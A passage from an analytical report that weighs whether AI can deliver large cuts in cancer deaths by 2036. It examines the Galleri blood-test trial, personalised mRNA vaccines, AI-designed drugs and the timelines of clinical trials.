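GRAIL emphasises the fall in stage 4 diagnoses. Bob Ragusa, then its chief executive, called the trial the strongest evidence so far that such a test can change the stage at which cancers are found across a population, CLP Magazine reported. Charles Swanton, one of the trial's leaders, acknowledges that it missed its primary goal but considers the fall clinically meaningful because the outlook for many cancers is much worse at stage 4.

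The editorial that accompanied the main paper gave "an unambiguous 'no'" to the question of whether the test was ready for population-wide screening. Richard Houlston of the Institute of Cancer Research in London argued that the researchers had presented their findings "far more positively than the overall results justify", according to Ground News. A study in *JAMA* also linked the trial to modest delays in cancer diagnosis in the regions that took part, plausibly because people with positive results needed the same scans and clinics as other patients, epocrates reported.

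On 23 September 2026, a panel advising the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) voted on Galleri, GRAIL's blood test for multiple cancers. All ten voting members agreed that it was safe, but they split six to four on whether it was effective, according to Disabled World's *FDA Panel Backs Galleri Multi-Cancer Early Detection Test* (2026). They then voted seven to two, with one abstention, that its benefits outweighed its risks. The panel objected to the phrase "early detection" because GRAIL had not shown that the test achieved it. One member who voted in favour said his yes was perhaps "a hopeful rather than an accurate one", according to ABC News' *FDA panel endorses first-of-a-kind cancer blood test from Grail* (2026). GRAIL expects approval in early 2027, according to MedTech Dive.

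The critics seem to be right about screening whole populations now. The stage 4 result is a good reason to keep following the volunteers, but a health service that bought the test today would be paying for a benefit nobody has demonstrated.

Other approaches are at an earlier stage. In November 2026 the British government announced a trial of several blood tests, some using AI, in more than 20,000 patients who see their family doctor about abdominal symptoms. Only 2–6% of urgent cancer referrals in England lead to a cancer diagnosis, so a test that helped doctors choose whom to refer could be useful even if it were not accurate enough to screen healthy people.

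### Deaths avoided by 2036

No trial has yet shown that a multi-cancer blood test prevents deaths, so any estimate has to come from models. *Clinical Significance of a Multicancer Screening Trial With Stage-Based End Points* describes a model that simulated the English trial before its results were known. It predicted 6–23% fewer late-stage cancers over three years and 6–9% fewer cancer deaths over five. In a more optimistic model, which GRAIL staff helped to write, yearly testing cut late-stage diagnoses by 49% and deaths within five years by 21% if tumours grow fast, according to epocrates' *Multi-cancer early detection test improves patient outcomes, study finds*. The real trial fell short of even the lowest of these predictions for late-stage cancer.

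Fewer late-stage diagnoses might not mean proportionately fewer deaths, either. Feng and colleagues pooled past trials that each screened for one of five cancers, to see how well a change in late-stage diagnoses predicts a change in deaths. One of the researchers told The Cancer Letter that this relationship is hard to infer for a test that combines many cancers, most of which nobody has screened for before. GRAIL stands by late-stage diagnoses as its endpoint and points out that the analysis covered only single-cancer screening.

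Even under generous assumptions, these kinds of screening would prevent at most about 14% of cancer deaths in the United States. Breast cancer causes about 7% of those deaths. If AI-supported mammography prevented a fifth of them, which is far more than the Swedish results suggest, total cancer deaths would fall by 1.4%. Lung cancer causes about a fifth of cancer deaths, so extending the 20% benefit of CT scans to every future lung cancer patient would prevent another 4%, even though many of these patients never smoked heavily enough to qualify for a scan. The independent model's best figure for blood tests adds 9%. The total counts some lung cancers twice and assumes that everyone takes every test.

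Ellison's forecast requires a fall of at least 50%, so 14% would be a substantial contribution. A realistic figure is probably a few percent, because many people will not come for testing and the benefits of screening arrive slowly. In past trials of mammography and bowel screening, it took about ten years to prevent one death per 1,000 people screened. The 1.5% annual decline also already includes some of the gain from existing programmes.

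AI could produce a much better test than Galleri, and a test that reliably found stage 1 tumours in the pancreas or ovary would change this estimate, but it would need to exist soon. The English trial began recruiting in 2021, and its researchers still expect to wait a few years before they can say whether Galleri saved lives. If a similar trial of a better test began in 2028, its first full results on cancer stage would come in about 2033, leaving three years for the test to reach patients before Ellison's later deadline.

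## New drugs and personalised vaccines

Earlier detection could supply only a small part of the fall in deaths that Ellison predicted, so most of it would have to come from better treatment. He has most vividly described the personalised cancer vaccine, which he said in January 2025 that robots could make in about 48 hours. Nobody makes one that fast. But on 22 October 2026, five days before his forecast, Moderna and Merck released detailed results from a phase 3 trial, the stage that compares a new treatment with standard care. Their personalised vaccine made melanoma less likely to return. This was the first phase 3 success for a personalised mRNA cancer vaccine, according to the European Society for Medical Oncology's *First positive phase III trial data for an individualised mRNA-based neoantigen therapy* (2026).

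### Making a vaccine for one patient

The process starts with a piece of the tumour, often from the operation to remove it, and a sample of the patient's blood or healthy tissue. A laboratory reads the DNA in both to find the cancer's mutations, which appear only in the tumour sample. It also reads the tumour's RNA, the working copies a cell makes of the genes it is using, because a mutation in an unused gene produces no protein for the immune system to attack. This sequencing typically takes two to three weeks, according to *Treating a systemic disease as a local one*, a paper on pancreatic cancer.

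Software then predicts which mutations the patient's immune system can detect. Cells break down their own proteins and display short fragments on their surface, held by molecules called HLA. T cells, the immune cells that kill infected and cancerous cells, inspect these fragments. HLA molecules vary from person to person, so T cells may be able to detect a mutation in one patient but not in another. For each mutation, the programs estimate whether the cell will cut out the altered fragment, whether the patient's HLA molecules will hold it and whether a T cell will react. The programs also prioritise mutations shared by many of the tumour's cells, as *Personalised neoantigen vaccines for precision oncology in Southeast Asia* explains.

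*ImmunoNX* (Singhal, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) describes software from Washington University in St Louis whose core tools have helped design vaccines for at least 185 patients. The computing takes two or three days, and specialists then spend seven to ten days reviewing the candidates. They check that each mutation really appears in the sequencing data and that the altered fragment doesn't match a normal protein elsewhere in the body. In a demonstration on a line of breast cancer cells, this process cut 322 candidates to 78, still far more than most vaccines can hold.

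The manufacturer encodes the chosen neoantigens in mRNA. Moderna's vaccine can include up to 34 and BioNTech's up to 20. An enzyme copies the mRNA from a DNA template within hours. The manufacturer then purifies it and wraps it in tiny fatty particles that carry it into cells. Before releasing the batch, the manufacturer must confirm that the sequence is correct and the product is pure and sterile. The standard sterility test takes 14 days because the laboratory must wait to see whether microbes grow. Regulators accept some faster tests for products that are needed sooner.

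| Step | Time it takes now | What AI could save |
|---|---|---|
| Biopsy or surgery | About a day, plus recovery | Nothing |
| Sequencing | Two to three weeks | Little |
| Choosing neoantigens | Two to three days of computing, seven to ten days of review | Most of it |
| Making and packaging the mRNA | Days to weeks | Some, through scheduling and robots |
| Quality checks | Two weeks with the standard sterility test | Little |

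### Two months, not 48 hours

In a BioNTech breast cancer trial, vaccines took an average of 69 days from receipt of the sample to release, with a range of 34 to 125 days, according to Sahin, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) in *Individualized mRNA vaccines evoke durable T cell immunity in adjuvant TNBC*. A review by Wei, Lin and colleagues (2026), *Artificial intelligence for translational personalized neoantigen cancer vaccine development*, reports that Moderna needed roughly six to eight weeks in its earlier melanoma trial, and that patients in BioNTech and Genentech's pancreatic cancer trial waited a median of 9.4 weeks between surgery and the first dose. General estimates vary more. *Progress on therapeutic mRNA vaccines for cancer* gives four to six weeks from sequencing to injection, while *Lung cancer vaccines to enhance immune checkpoint inhibitor therapy* gives three to four months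 for personalised vaccines of all kinds.

Production would therefore have to be about 35 times as fast as BioNTech's average to meet Ellison's figure, and 17 times as fast as it was for the company's quickest vaccine. AI can't provide most of that speedup. If BioNTech's selection took about as long as Washington University's and AI cut that time to zero, the average would fall from 69 days to between 56 and 60.

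Ellison's claim is more reasonable if 48 hours covers only the robotic production of the mRNA, as his first wording at the White House suggested. The chemistry is quick enough for that. Production times have also fallen a long way. BioNTech took about 103 days to make its first personalised melanoma vaccine, from choosing the mutations to releasing the product, and some vaccines made from synthetic protein fragments took 18 weeks or more to reach the patient. Sahin and colleagues note that their breast cancer trial was not meant to show how fast they could work.

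That trial also included a type of vaccine that could be given sooner. While the first three patients waited for their personal vaccines, they received ready-made ones that BioNTech had chosen for each patient from a stock of eight. These targeted normal proteins that tumours often produce, rather than the patient's own mutations. A hospital could plausibly match a patient to a stored vaccine within 48 hours of testing the tumour, but the treatment would be less personal than the one Ellison described.

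Cancer scientists seem to have said little publicly in 2025 about Ellison's 48-hour figure. Most of the argument took place on social media, where critics said he had underestimated the complexity of the immune system and of vaccine development, according to Public Health Communications Collaborative's *Claims about AI-driven mRNA vaccines stirs up controversy*. Others defended mRNA technology in general, and some repeated false stories about COVID-19 vaccines causing cancer. Mugglehead's *AI behemoth Project Stargate will revolutionize cancer treatment, Oracle founder Ellison says* included criticism from Robert Malone, an early mRNA researcher who opposed widespread COVID-19 vaccination. The scientific papers are a better guide than these reactions, which don't amount to an expert verdict. The papers support the basic idea of the vaccine but contradict the 48-hour figure.

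Speed matters most for patients whose cancer is growing quickly. In an early trial of Moderna's vaccine in advanced head and neck cancer, 6 of 28 patients dropped out for medical reasons before they could have it. *Personalized mRNA Neoantigen Vaccines in Cancer* notes that the tumour can also change while the vaccine is being made, so some of the chosen targets may be out of date by the first injection. Speed matters less after successful surgery. Moderna's course is nine injections, three weeks apart, so it lasts about 24 weeks however quickly the first dose arrives.

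### The melanoma trials

Moderna and Merck give their vaccine, intismeran autogene, with Merck's Keytruda (pembrolizumab), an established drug that releases a brake on T cells. The vaccine is meant to generate T cells that recognise the tumour, and Keytruda is meant to keep them attacking it.

Their first randomised trial enrolled 157 patients whose surgeons had removed a high-risk melanoma. Of these, 107 were assigned the vaccine and Keytruda, and 50 Keytruda alone. After 18 months, 79% of the vaccine group were alive without a recurrence, compared with 62% of the Keytruda-only group. In June, Merck (2026) reported that after a median follow-up of five years, the vaccine group's risk of recurrence or death was still 49% lower. The death rate was also lower in the vaccine group, but with only 14 deaths in the whole trial, this difference could easily be due to chance. Patients and doctors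 also knew who was getting the vaccine, which can influence how patients report symptoms and when doctors order scans.

The phase 3 trial fixed that weakness by giving the control group a placebo. *Merck, Moderna Cancer Vaccine Cuts Melanoma Recurrence Risk by 42%* (Steinzor, 2026) reports that the trial enrolled 1,137 patients with stage 2B to stage 4 melanoma whose visible cancer had been completely removed. All received Keytruda, and they were randomly assigned to add either the vaccine (two-thirds of patients) or a placebo (one-third). Half of the patients had been followed for at least 24.6 months.

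| Result | Vaccine and Keytruda | Placebo and Keytruda | Reduction in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alive without recurrence at two years | 82.2% | 70.0% | 42% |
| Alive without distant metastasis at two years | 88.5% | 80.2% | 38% |
| Severe side effects from treatment | 14.2% | 13.4% | None |

The percentages in the last column compare how often recurrences or deaths occurred over the whole follow-up. At two years, about 12 more patients in every 100 were alive and free of melanoma, so doctors would have to vaccinate about eight people for one to benefit in that time. The statistical range for the 42% is 25% to 55%, so chance is a very unlikely explanation.

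During the first six months, while patients were still receiving their injections, the two groups did equally badly. After that, the vaccine group's risk was 58% lower. This timing supports the theory behind the vaccine, since an immune response that takes months to build would produce the same pattern. A patient whose cancer is likely to return within weeks would therefore gain little, even from a vaccine that arrived in two days.

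The benefit was larger, at 49%, when the companies left out people who never received a planned dose of vaccine or placebo. Some of those people had presumably relapsed or withdrawn while they waited, so producing the vaccine faster might improve the overall result.

Georgina Long of Melanoma Institute Australia, who led the trial, called it "proof of concept" for a new way to activate the immune system, according to OncLive's *Dr Long on INTerpath-001 Data for Intismeran Autogene Plus Pembrolizumab* (2026). Moderna's shares fell 21%. The 42% was at the low end of what investors had hoped for after the smaller trial's 49%. In *Moderna, Merck shares fall on eagerly anticipated cancer vaccine results*, Gardner (2026) nevertheless judged that the vaccine had met very high expectations, and quoted an analyst who attributed the fall to traders selling on the news.

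The investment bank RBC argued that giving immunotherapy before surgery, while the tumour is still there to activate T cells, might work about as well as the vaccine for less money. The phase 3 trial didn't test this, since everyone in it started treatment after surgery. It also doesn't show how much AI contributed, because it compared a vaccine with no vaccine and didn't test whether neoantigens chosen by newer software work better than those chosen by older software.

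Too few patients have died for the companies to report whether the vaccine helps people live longer, although they say the trend is favourable. Even if it cut melanoma deaths across the United States by 42%, it would prevent about 3,600 of the roughly 8,500 expected in 2026, or 0.6% of the country's cancer deaths. The vaccine's importance for Ellison's forecast depends on whether it works in other cancers.

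### Pancreatic cancer and other tumours

Melanoma is a favourable cancer to start with because sunlight causes many of its mutations, which give vaccine designers plenty of neoantigens to choose from. In Moderna's first trial, 91% of patients received a vaccine targeting the full 34 neoantigens. Pancreatic cancer has far fewer mutations and has resisted nearly every immune treatment doctors have tried.

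BioNTech and Genentech tested their vaccine, autogene cevumeran, in a phase 1 trial of 16 patients who had had surgery for pancreatic cancer. The patients also received a drug that keeps T cells from being suppressed, followed by chemotherapy. Eight of them developed T cells against the vaccine's targets. After a median follow-up of 3.2 years, more than half of those eight were still free of recurrence, so researchers could not yet calculate a median time to relapse. In the other eight, the median was 13.4 months, according to Wei and colleagues. *Messenger RNA vaccines and beyond* notes that some of the T cells produced in response to the vaccine lasted for up to two years.

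These are striking results for pancreatic cancer, but they compare patients who responded to the vaccine with patients who didn't. People with stronger immune systems or less aggressive tumours might respond better and also live longer, even if the vaccine had no effect on their cancer. The trial had no unvaccinated group to rule this out. A randomised phase 2 trial of about 260 patients, which began in 2023, should be a much better test.

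Other personalised vaccines have been tried in small groups, as this selection from Wei and colleagues and Sahin and colleagues shows.

| Cancer | Patients vaccinated | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney, after surgery | 9 | No recurrences after a median of 40 months |
| Triple-negative breast, after surgery | 14 | 11 free of relapse, for up to six years |
| Liver, advanced | 36 | Tumours shrank substantially in 31% and disappeared from scans in 3 patients |
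| Head and neck, advanced | 22 | Tumours shrank substantially in 27% |

None of these trials had a control group. Some patients who had surgery would have stayed well anyway, and those with advanced cancer also received Keytruda, which shrinks some tumours on its own.

Larger trials are under way. Merck (2026) listed nine trials of the Moderna vaccine in August 2026, including three phase 3 trials in lung cancer with main results expected in June 2030, May 2033 and August 2034. The results could come sooner, because the phase 3 melanoma trial, listed for October 2029, met its main goal at an early check more than three years ahead of schedule. If the lung cancer trials were equally early, the first could report in 2027 and the last in 2031.

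### How AI looks for new drugs

Most cancer drugs are small molecules or antibodies rather than vaccines, and a company can make them in bulk for every patient with the right kind of tumour. AI helps mainly in choosing a target and designing a drug that acts on it.

The target is usually a protein that the tumour needs and healthy tissue can do without. To find candidates, researchers switch off genes one at a time in hundreds of lines of cancer cells and record which cells die. Machine-learning programs look for patterns in the results, such as a gene that only cells with a particular mutation need to survive. They can combine these patterns with data on patients' tumours and published research to rank the proteins by how promising they look. Biologists still have to test the highest-ranked ones, because a protein that cells need in a dish may be unimportant in a patient.

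Once researchers have a target, they need to know its shape. AlphaFold, a system from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its sequence. Working out a structure used to take months or years in the laboratory. Chemists look for a pocket in the structure where a drug could lodge, and a generative model proposes molecules that might fit. Other models estimate how tightly each molecule will bind, whether the body will absorb it and whether it is likely to be toxic. Chemists make and test the few most promising molecules, then use the measurements to improve the next predictions.

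Researchers use the same cycle to improve vaccines. Wei and colleagues describe two programs, AGILE and LiON, that predict which new fats will best carry mRNA into cells, so chemists can make a few promising ones instead of testing thousands at random.

The best evidence so far that AI can both choose a drug target and design the drug comes from outside cancer. Insilico Medicine's software did both for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a fatal scarring of the lungs, and the resulting drug is called rentosertib. In a 12-week trial of 71 patients, published in 2025, lung capacity rose by an average of 98 millilitres on the highest dose and fell by 20 millilitres on placebo. The trial was small and short, but the drug seems to have some benefit.

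### AI-designed cancer drugs in patients

The record is thinner in cancer, where no drug whose design began with AI seems to have won approval. This is hard to establish exactly because almost every company now uses some machine learning and "AI-designed" has no agreed meaning. These four drugs all relied heavily on computation and give a fair idea of the range of results.

| Drug and company | Cancer | What happened |
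|---|---|---|
| Zovegalisib (Relay Therapeutics) | Breast | Median of about 10 months before the cancer grew, in a trial without a control group; phase 3 began in 2025 |
| REC-617 (Recursion) | Several solid tumours | By December 2024, one lasting response among fewer than 20 patients |
| EXS-21546 (Exscientia) | Several solid tumours | Exscientia stopped the trial in 2023 because a safe dose seemed unlikely to work well enough |
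| SGR-2921 (Schrödinger) | Acute myeloid leukaemia | Schrödinger stopped development in 2025 after two deaths linked to the drug |

Zovegalisib is the most promising of these. It targets PI3Kα, a protein that is mutated in roughly 40% of cases of the most common type of breast cancer. Healthy cells use the normal version to respond to insulin, so earlier drugs that blocked both versions often caused high blood sugar. Relay ran detailed computer simulations of how the protein moves and found a difference between the two versions that a drug could exploit. Computation should be well suited to this kind of problem, but the cancer still started growing again in half the patients within about ten months. A drug like this can be valuable even if it doesn't cure anyone whose disease has spread.

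These failures are typical of cancer research, where most drugs that enter human trials never reach the market. But they show that a molecule can fit its target well and still harm patients or fail to help them.

### Why tumours come back

Tumour cells acquire new mutations as they divide, so a large tumour contains many related but genetically different families of cells. The ones that treatment can't kill survive and multiply.

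A simple calculation shows how hard this is to overcome. A tumour about a centimetre across contains very roughly a billion cells. Suppose that one cell in a million happens to be resistant to a drug. If the drug kills every other cell, a thousand survive and the tumour grows back from them. Now add a second drug that also fails against one cell in a million, for unrelated reasons. The expected number of cells that resist both is

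1,000,000,000 × (1/1,000,000) × (1/1,000,000) = 0.001

so there is only about one chance in a thousand that any cell survives. This is much of the reason why combinations of drugs cure most children with leukaemia, when the same drugs given singly used to bring only a few months' remission. But a patient with widespread disease may have a thousand times as many cells, and at that size the expected number of survivors is back up to one.

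A tumour cell can escape even a vaccine with 34 targets, because T cells can recognise those targets only when the cell displays them on HLA molecules. A cell that stops making these molecules no longer displays any of the targets.

Three of the 14 women in Sahin and colleagues' breast cancer trial relapsed. In one, the original tumour had few of the relevant HLA molecules, and cells without them multiplied during vaccination. Another had inherited a BRCA mutation, which raises the risk of breast cancer, and developed a genetically distinct second tumour that her vaccine was not designed to target. The third had the weakest immune response of the group. She later went into complete remission on a drug that releases the brake on T cells, so another treatment can still work after a vaccine fails.

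Tumours can also suppress immune cells that recognise them, and other medicines may weaken the immune response further. Wei and colleagues cite a vaccine trial in glioblastoma, an aggressive brain cancer, in which only two of the five patients tested developed T cells against the vaccine. Those two were the only ones not taking dexamethasone, a steroid that reduces brain swelling but also weakens the immune system.

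Chemotherapy damages healthy tissue because it attacks dividing cells in general, and many newer drugs hit proteins that normal organs need. But healthy cells don't carry the tumour's mutations, so T cells trained on neoantigens should leave them alone. The low rate of severe side effects in the melanoma trial fits this. However, a usable fragment has to be both unique to the tumour and visible to T cells, and cancers with few mutations may have few such fragments.

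### The case that AI changes this

The best argument for optimism is that current software chooses neoantigens poorly, which leaves room for improvement. In the pancreatic trial, only 25 of the 230 neoantigens that patients received, or 11%, produced a measurable T-cell response. One study that Wei and colleagues cite found that tumour cells display only about 22% of the fragments that programs predict they will. At a success rate of 11%, about four of the targets in a 34-target vaccine would work. Raising the rate to 50% would increase that to 17, in the same injection and at little extra cost. The phase 3 trial has now shown that a personalised vaccine can help patients, and better predictions could make such vaccines more effective.

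AI also tends to get better at this kind of problem with more data, and every vaccinated patient provides up to 34 new examples of what the immune system does and doesn't recognise. Newer programs model the shape of the T-cell receptor as it meets the fragment, and Wei and colleagues report that some of them make better predictions for fragments that were not in their training data. AI may also find targets outside the genes that researchers usually search. If many patients share some of these targets, companies could make vaccines in advance, which would remove the two-month wait.

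Design is also becoming accessible to more people. According to POZ, *The Australian* reported in March 2026 that a technology entrepreneur had used AI to create a personalised vaccine for his dog's cancer. A single case can't show that a vaccine works, but a few years ago almost no one outside a specialist laboratory could have done a project like this.

The optimistic view is that AI will find several good ways to attack each patient's cancer, combine them so that few cancer cells can resist them all, and revise the combination when the tumour changes. Nothing known about cancer rules that out. Sahin and colleagues found vaccine-trained T cells still present in one patient after six years, which suggests that the immune system could control the cancer for long enough to amount to a cure.

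There are good reasons to expect slower progress. The measured success rate depends partly on the test. In the breast cancer trial, a quick method detected responses to about 17% of targets, while a more sensitive method, used on eight of the patients, detected responses to 52%. Many targets may therefore already produce weak responses, in which case better software would add less than the 11% figure implies. Wei and colleagues still regard T-cell recognition as a major unsolved problem, because researchers have few examples of receptors matched to the fragments they recognise. Much of the training data also comes from people of European descent, so the predictions may be less reliable for other patients, although researchers disagree about how much. Even a perfect choice of neoantigens would not help against a tumour cell that displays none of them.

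Lung cancer causes a fifth of American cancer deaths, so success there would help far more people than success in melanoma. Probably fewer than a third of lung cancer deaths occur in people whose tumours surgeons could at first remove. Even if the share were a third, a vaccine that prevented 42% of those deaths would reduce total cancer deaths by only about 3%. To contribute much more than that by 2036, vaccines would have to work in people whose cancer has already spread. Only two of the nine Moderna and Merck trials test this, one in melanoma and one in lung cancer. Both are phase 2 trials with fewer than 200 patients, and the companies expect their main results in 2028 and 2029.

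## Clinical trials and the time they take

Doctors must test a new cancer treatment on some patients before others can have it, and that testing usually takes about ten years. Ellison's forecast depends on shortening it. Nagraj's one-line summary of the keynote mentions no other way AI would make cancers disappear. According to Or-El, Ellison argues that big research hospitals run most trials and so miss many patients, while Oracle's software could let people join from anywhere.

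Ellison is right about the problem. In 2019, Joseph Unger and colleagues pooled studies of American cancer patients and found that for about 56% of them, the hospital had no suitable trial open. Another 22% were ineligible for an open trial, and only about 8% joined one. Opening trials at more hospitals would be fairer to patients and give researchers results from a wider range of people, but it might not bring cures forward by several years.

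### The African network

Ellison's example was a trial network in Africa. Or-El does not name it, but it is almost certainly the Africa Clinical Research Network (ACRN), which uses Oracle's software. Tariro Makadzange, an infectious-disease doctor, founded it and runs it from Harare, Zimbabwe. The Gates Foundation and the Ellison Institute of Technology (EIT) were its first backers, according to Schell's *Why Africa Could Be The Next Frontier For Clinical Trials* (2026).

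About a fifth of the world's people live in Africa, but only about 3% of clinical trials take place there. Makadzange wants to raise that to 15% within a decade. Schell reports that nearly 600 sites and investigators applied to join the network, and that her team had chosen 35 sites by March 2026. Two months later, Oracle (2026) put the number at 59, in 14 countries. EIT's web page *Africa Clinical Research Network* lists only 19 sites in seven countries. That figure may count only sites already working.

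The network does not seem to have published a total number of patients. The clearest figure is its target of recruiting 1,106 pregnant women in Zimbabwe, Rwanda and Tanzania for its first trial with Oracle, which began in February 2026. The researchers want to know whether quick tests can predict severe complications of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy condition involving high blood pressure. Makadzange includes cancer among the network's fields in ACRP's *A Visit with the Africa Clinical Research Network* (2026), but the five studies that EIT describes as active or about to start cover maternal and child health, HIV and epidemiology.

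About half of the sites that applied still kept their records on paper, so software can't yet search those records for suitable patients. A cancer trial also needs scanners, pathologists and a reliable supply of drugs. ACRN may well be valuable to African patients and scientists, but it is unlikely to speed up cancer drug testing much before 2031.

### From the first dose to approval

Researchers usually test a new cancer drug in three phases. In phase 1 they give it to a few dozen people, starting with a very low dose and gradually raising it until they find one that is safe enough and likely to work. In phase 2 they give that dose to perhaps 50 to 300 people and see whether their tumours shrink or stop growing. In phase 3 they randomly assign several hundred patients or more to the new drug or to standard care, then compare the results. The company then sends the evidence to a regulator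 such as the FDA, which decides whether to approve the drug for sale.

The figures below come from the Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an American trade group that analysed drug development between 2011 and 2020. The durations are averages for all diseases and include the gaps between trials, but the success rates are for cancer drugs alone.

| Stage | Average duration | Cancer drugs that pass | Remaining out of 100 |
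|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 2.3 years | 49% | 49 |
| Phase 2 | 3.6 years | 25% | 12 |
| Phase 3 | 3.3 years | 48% | 6 |
| Application and review | 1.3 years | 92% | 5 |
| Whole process | 10.5 years | 5% | 5 |

Development has not become faster since then. IQVIA (2026), a company that runs trials and collects data for drug makers, reports that the median was ten years in 2025, again for all diseases, matching the longest time of the past decade. For cancer alone, *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites an average of 10.8 years for the three phases and a success rate below 5%.

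Other methods give higher success rates. *A cross-sectional study on the first-in-human trials of anticancer drugs* (Mukaida and Maeda, 2025) covers cancer drugs that entered human testing between 2007 and 2017. Of those first tested in the United States, 10.3% won approval there. In Japan, six of 22 did, but large companies ran most of the Japanese trials and had probably picked their better candidates. IQVIA's measure for cancer rose from 4% in 2022 to 10% in 2023, according to Business Wire. The true rate is probably between 5% and 10%.

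Drugs designed with AI seem to pass phase 1 more often. IQVIA found a 75% success rate in the latest three years for AI-enabled programmes at small drug companies. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* gives a phase 1 success rate of 80–90% for molecules from companies built around AI, but only about 40% in phase 2, close to the usual rate across all diseases. Phase 1 mainly tests whether a molecule is safe and behaves well in the body, and AI is good at designing for those properties. Phase 2 tests whether acting on the chosen target helps the patient. The sample was only about sixty molecules, and many AI companies have worked on familiar targets, where safety problems are less likely.

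If AI raised the phase 1 success rate for cancer drugs to 85% and changed nothing else, about 9% of them would reach the market instead of 5%. Many of the others would still fail after years of testing.

### One drug, starting in January 2027

Suppose a company gives a new drug for advanced lung cancer to its first patient in January 2027, and the drug succeeds at every stage. At average speed, phase 1 ends in April 2029, phase 2 in November 2032 and phase 3 in March 2036. Approval comes in July 2037, nine months after Ellison's later deadline.

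If AI cut the time spent on recruitment and paperwork by three quarters, the rest of the time would stay the same. Treatment and observation in phase 1 would still take perhaps 12 months, because doctors have to wait several weeks after each increase in dose to see whether side effects appear. Phase 2 would take perhaps 18 months, to see how long the tumours stay under control. The regulator's review would take eight months, the FDA's usual target for a new drug under priority review.

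The length of phase 3 depends on how quickly patients die. If survival is the endpoint, statisticians can't compare the two groups until there have been enough deaths. For two groups of equal size, the number they need is roughly

deaths needed ≈ 31.4 / (ln *h*)²

where *h* is the death rate on the new drug divided by the death rate on standard care, and ln is the natural logarithm. That many deaths gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the usual standard of significance. If the drug lowers the death rate by a quarter, *h* is 0.75 and the trial needs about 380 deaths.

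Suppose the company recruits 600 patients, and half of such patients die within a year on standard care. If recruitment takes two years, the 380th death comes about 33 months after the first patient joins. If it takes six months, that death comes after about 23 months. Recruitment is 18 months shorter, but the result arrives only ten months sooner, because doctors in the slower trial were already following the early patients while they looked for the rest.

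| Milestone | Average speed | Recruitment and paperwork cut by three quarters |
|---|---|---|
| First patient | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| End of phase 1 | April 2029 | April 2028 |
| End of phase 2 | November 2032 | May 2030 |
| End of phase 3 | March 2036 | May 2032 |
| Approval | July 2037 | January 2033 |

Saving more than four years would put the drug on the market well before 2036, but it would still miss 2031. Treatment, waiting and review alone would take about 58 months, until November 2031, even if the company could recruit every participant instantly and do no paperwork.

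The company could shorten phase 3 further by enrolling more people. If it kept recruiting at the faster rate for a full year, it would have 1,200 patients, and the 380th death would come after about 14 months instead of 23. Ellison's idea of letting patients join from anywhere could help most here. But doctors would have observed the average patient for only about eight months, and some benefits take longer to appear. Moderna's melanoma vaccine made no visible difference for the first six months. Deaths also take much longer to accumulate after successful surgery, so the vaccine's effect on survival is still unknown.

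By the same formula, a trial of a drug that halved the death rate would need only about 65 deaths. Vemurafenib, one of the new melanoma drugs of 2011, was about that effective. Its phase 3 trial began in January 2010, and by the end of that year the researchers could see that it had cut the death rate by more than 60%. The FDA approved it the following August. Ellison is predicting treatments at least this good, so their trials may be shorter than average. But melanoma treated with vemurafenib typically started growing again within about half a year. A short trial can show that patients live longer, but researchers have to wait years to find out whether they are cured.

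Even if superintelligence arrives soon and can predict trial results well enough to replace trials, researchers would have to check its predictions against real trials, probably many of them, before a regulator could rely on them. AI-designed drugs have had ordinary results in phase 2 trials, which suggests that AI cannot yet predict results that well.

### Using AI to find patients

A cancer trial can have dozens of entry rules about things like mutations, earlier treatments and kidney function. Staff usually check them against each patient's record by hand. A matching program turns the rules into separate questions, searches the doctors' notes and test results for answers, and lists the patients who seem to qualify. Staff then check the list and invite the patients.

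There is good evidence that AI screening speeds up recruitment. Researchers at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, randomly assigned about 4,500 possible participants in a heart failure trial to AI-assisted or manual screening. Staff enrolled 35 people from the AI group and 19 from the manual group, according to results published in 2025. The Mayo Clinic reported that enrolment in its breast cancer drug trials rose from 3.5 to 6.3 patients a month after it adopted IBM's Watson software. The clinic had also assigned coordinators to screening, which may explain part of the increase.

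A faster search for patients at one hospital may not shorten the whole trial by as much, because other trials may be recruiting the same patients. The IQVIA Institute, the company's research arm, found that cancer trials had begun to enrol faster but that trials in general still took longer, partly because cancer trials made up more of the total. The gaps between one trial and the next also grew by three months. AI may be able to do more to shorten those gaps, since companies spend much of that time on analysis, planning and contracts.

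Oracle hopes to use its hospital data for this kind of matching. On 20 October 2026, a week before Ellison's forecast, it announced an agreement with the drug company AstraZeneca. The two companies signed a non-binding term sheet and did not disclose its value, according to Stan (2026), in *AstraZeneca and Oracle team up on AI to find patients*. AstraZeneca brings its knowledge of drugs and trials, and Oracle brings computing, AI and hospital data with the patients' names removed.

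They plan to start with high blood pressure in Abu Dhabi, working with M42, a health-care company there. Doctors will look for people whose blood pressure is not under control, treat them according to existing guidelines and enroll more of them in trials. Stan reports that cancer is among the subjects of later projects in the United States, the Middle East and Europe. Oracle's announcement is more tentative, listing cancer as one of several areas the companies "could" explore.

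High blood pressure is a sensible place to begin because many people have it and doctors can tell within weeks whether a drug lowers it. M42 cited an estimate that it affects 35% of people in the country, according to EconoTimes' *AstraZeneca and Oracle Plan AI Trial Recruitment Program in Abu Dhabi* (2026). A cancer trial has far fewer eligible patients and takes longer to produce results, so success in Abu Dhabi would be only weak evidence that the method can speed up cancer trials. In November Oracle also introduced AI agents that look for operational problems in trials and recommend actions for staff to approve, which could reduce paperwork.

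### Approving drugs on earlier evidence

A regulator can save more time by accepting an earlier sign that a drug works. A *surrogate endpoint* is a measurement that stands in for the benefit patients want, such as tumour shrinkage in place of longer survival. Since 1992 the FDA has been able to grant *accelerated approval* to a drug for a serious disease if its effect on a surrogate is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company then has to confirm the benefit in a further trial, and the FDA can withdraw the approval if the company doesn't.

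Some drugs have reached the market very quickly this way. AstraZeneca gave its lung cancer drug osimertinib to the first patient in March 2013, and the FDA granted accelerated approval in November 2015, two years and eight months later. At that speed, a drug that entered human testing in January 2027 would reach the market in September 2029. It helped that osimertinib targets a specific mutation, so doctors knew which patients to choose, and that it shrank most of their tumours.

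By the end of August 2025, the FDA had granted 230 accelerated approvals for uses of cancer drugs, according to *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials*. The agency based 161 of them on single-arm trials, which have no control group and so can't show whether a drug helps patients live longer. Withdrawals rose sharply between 2021 and 2025.

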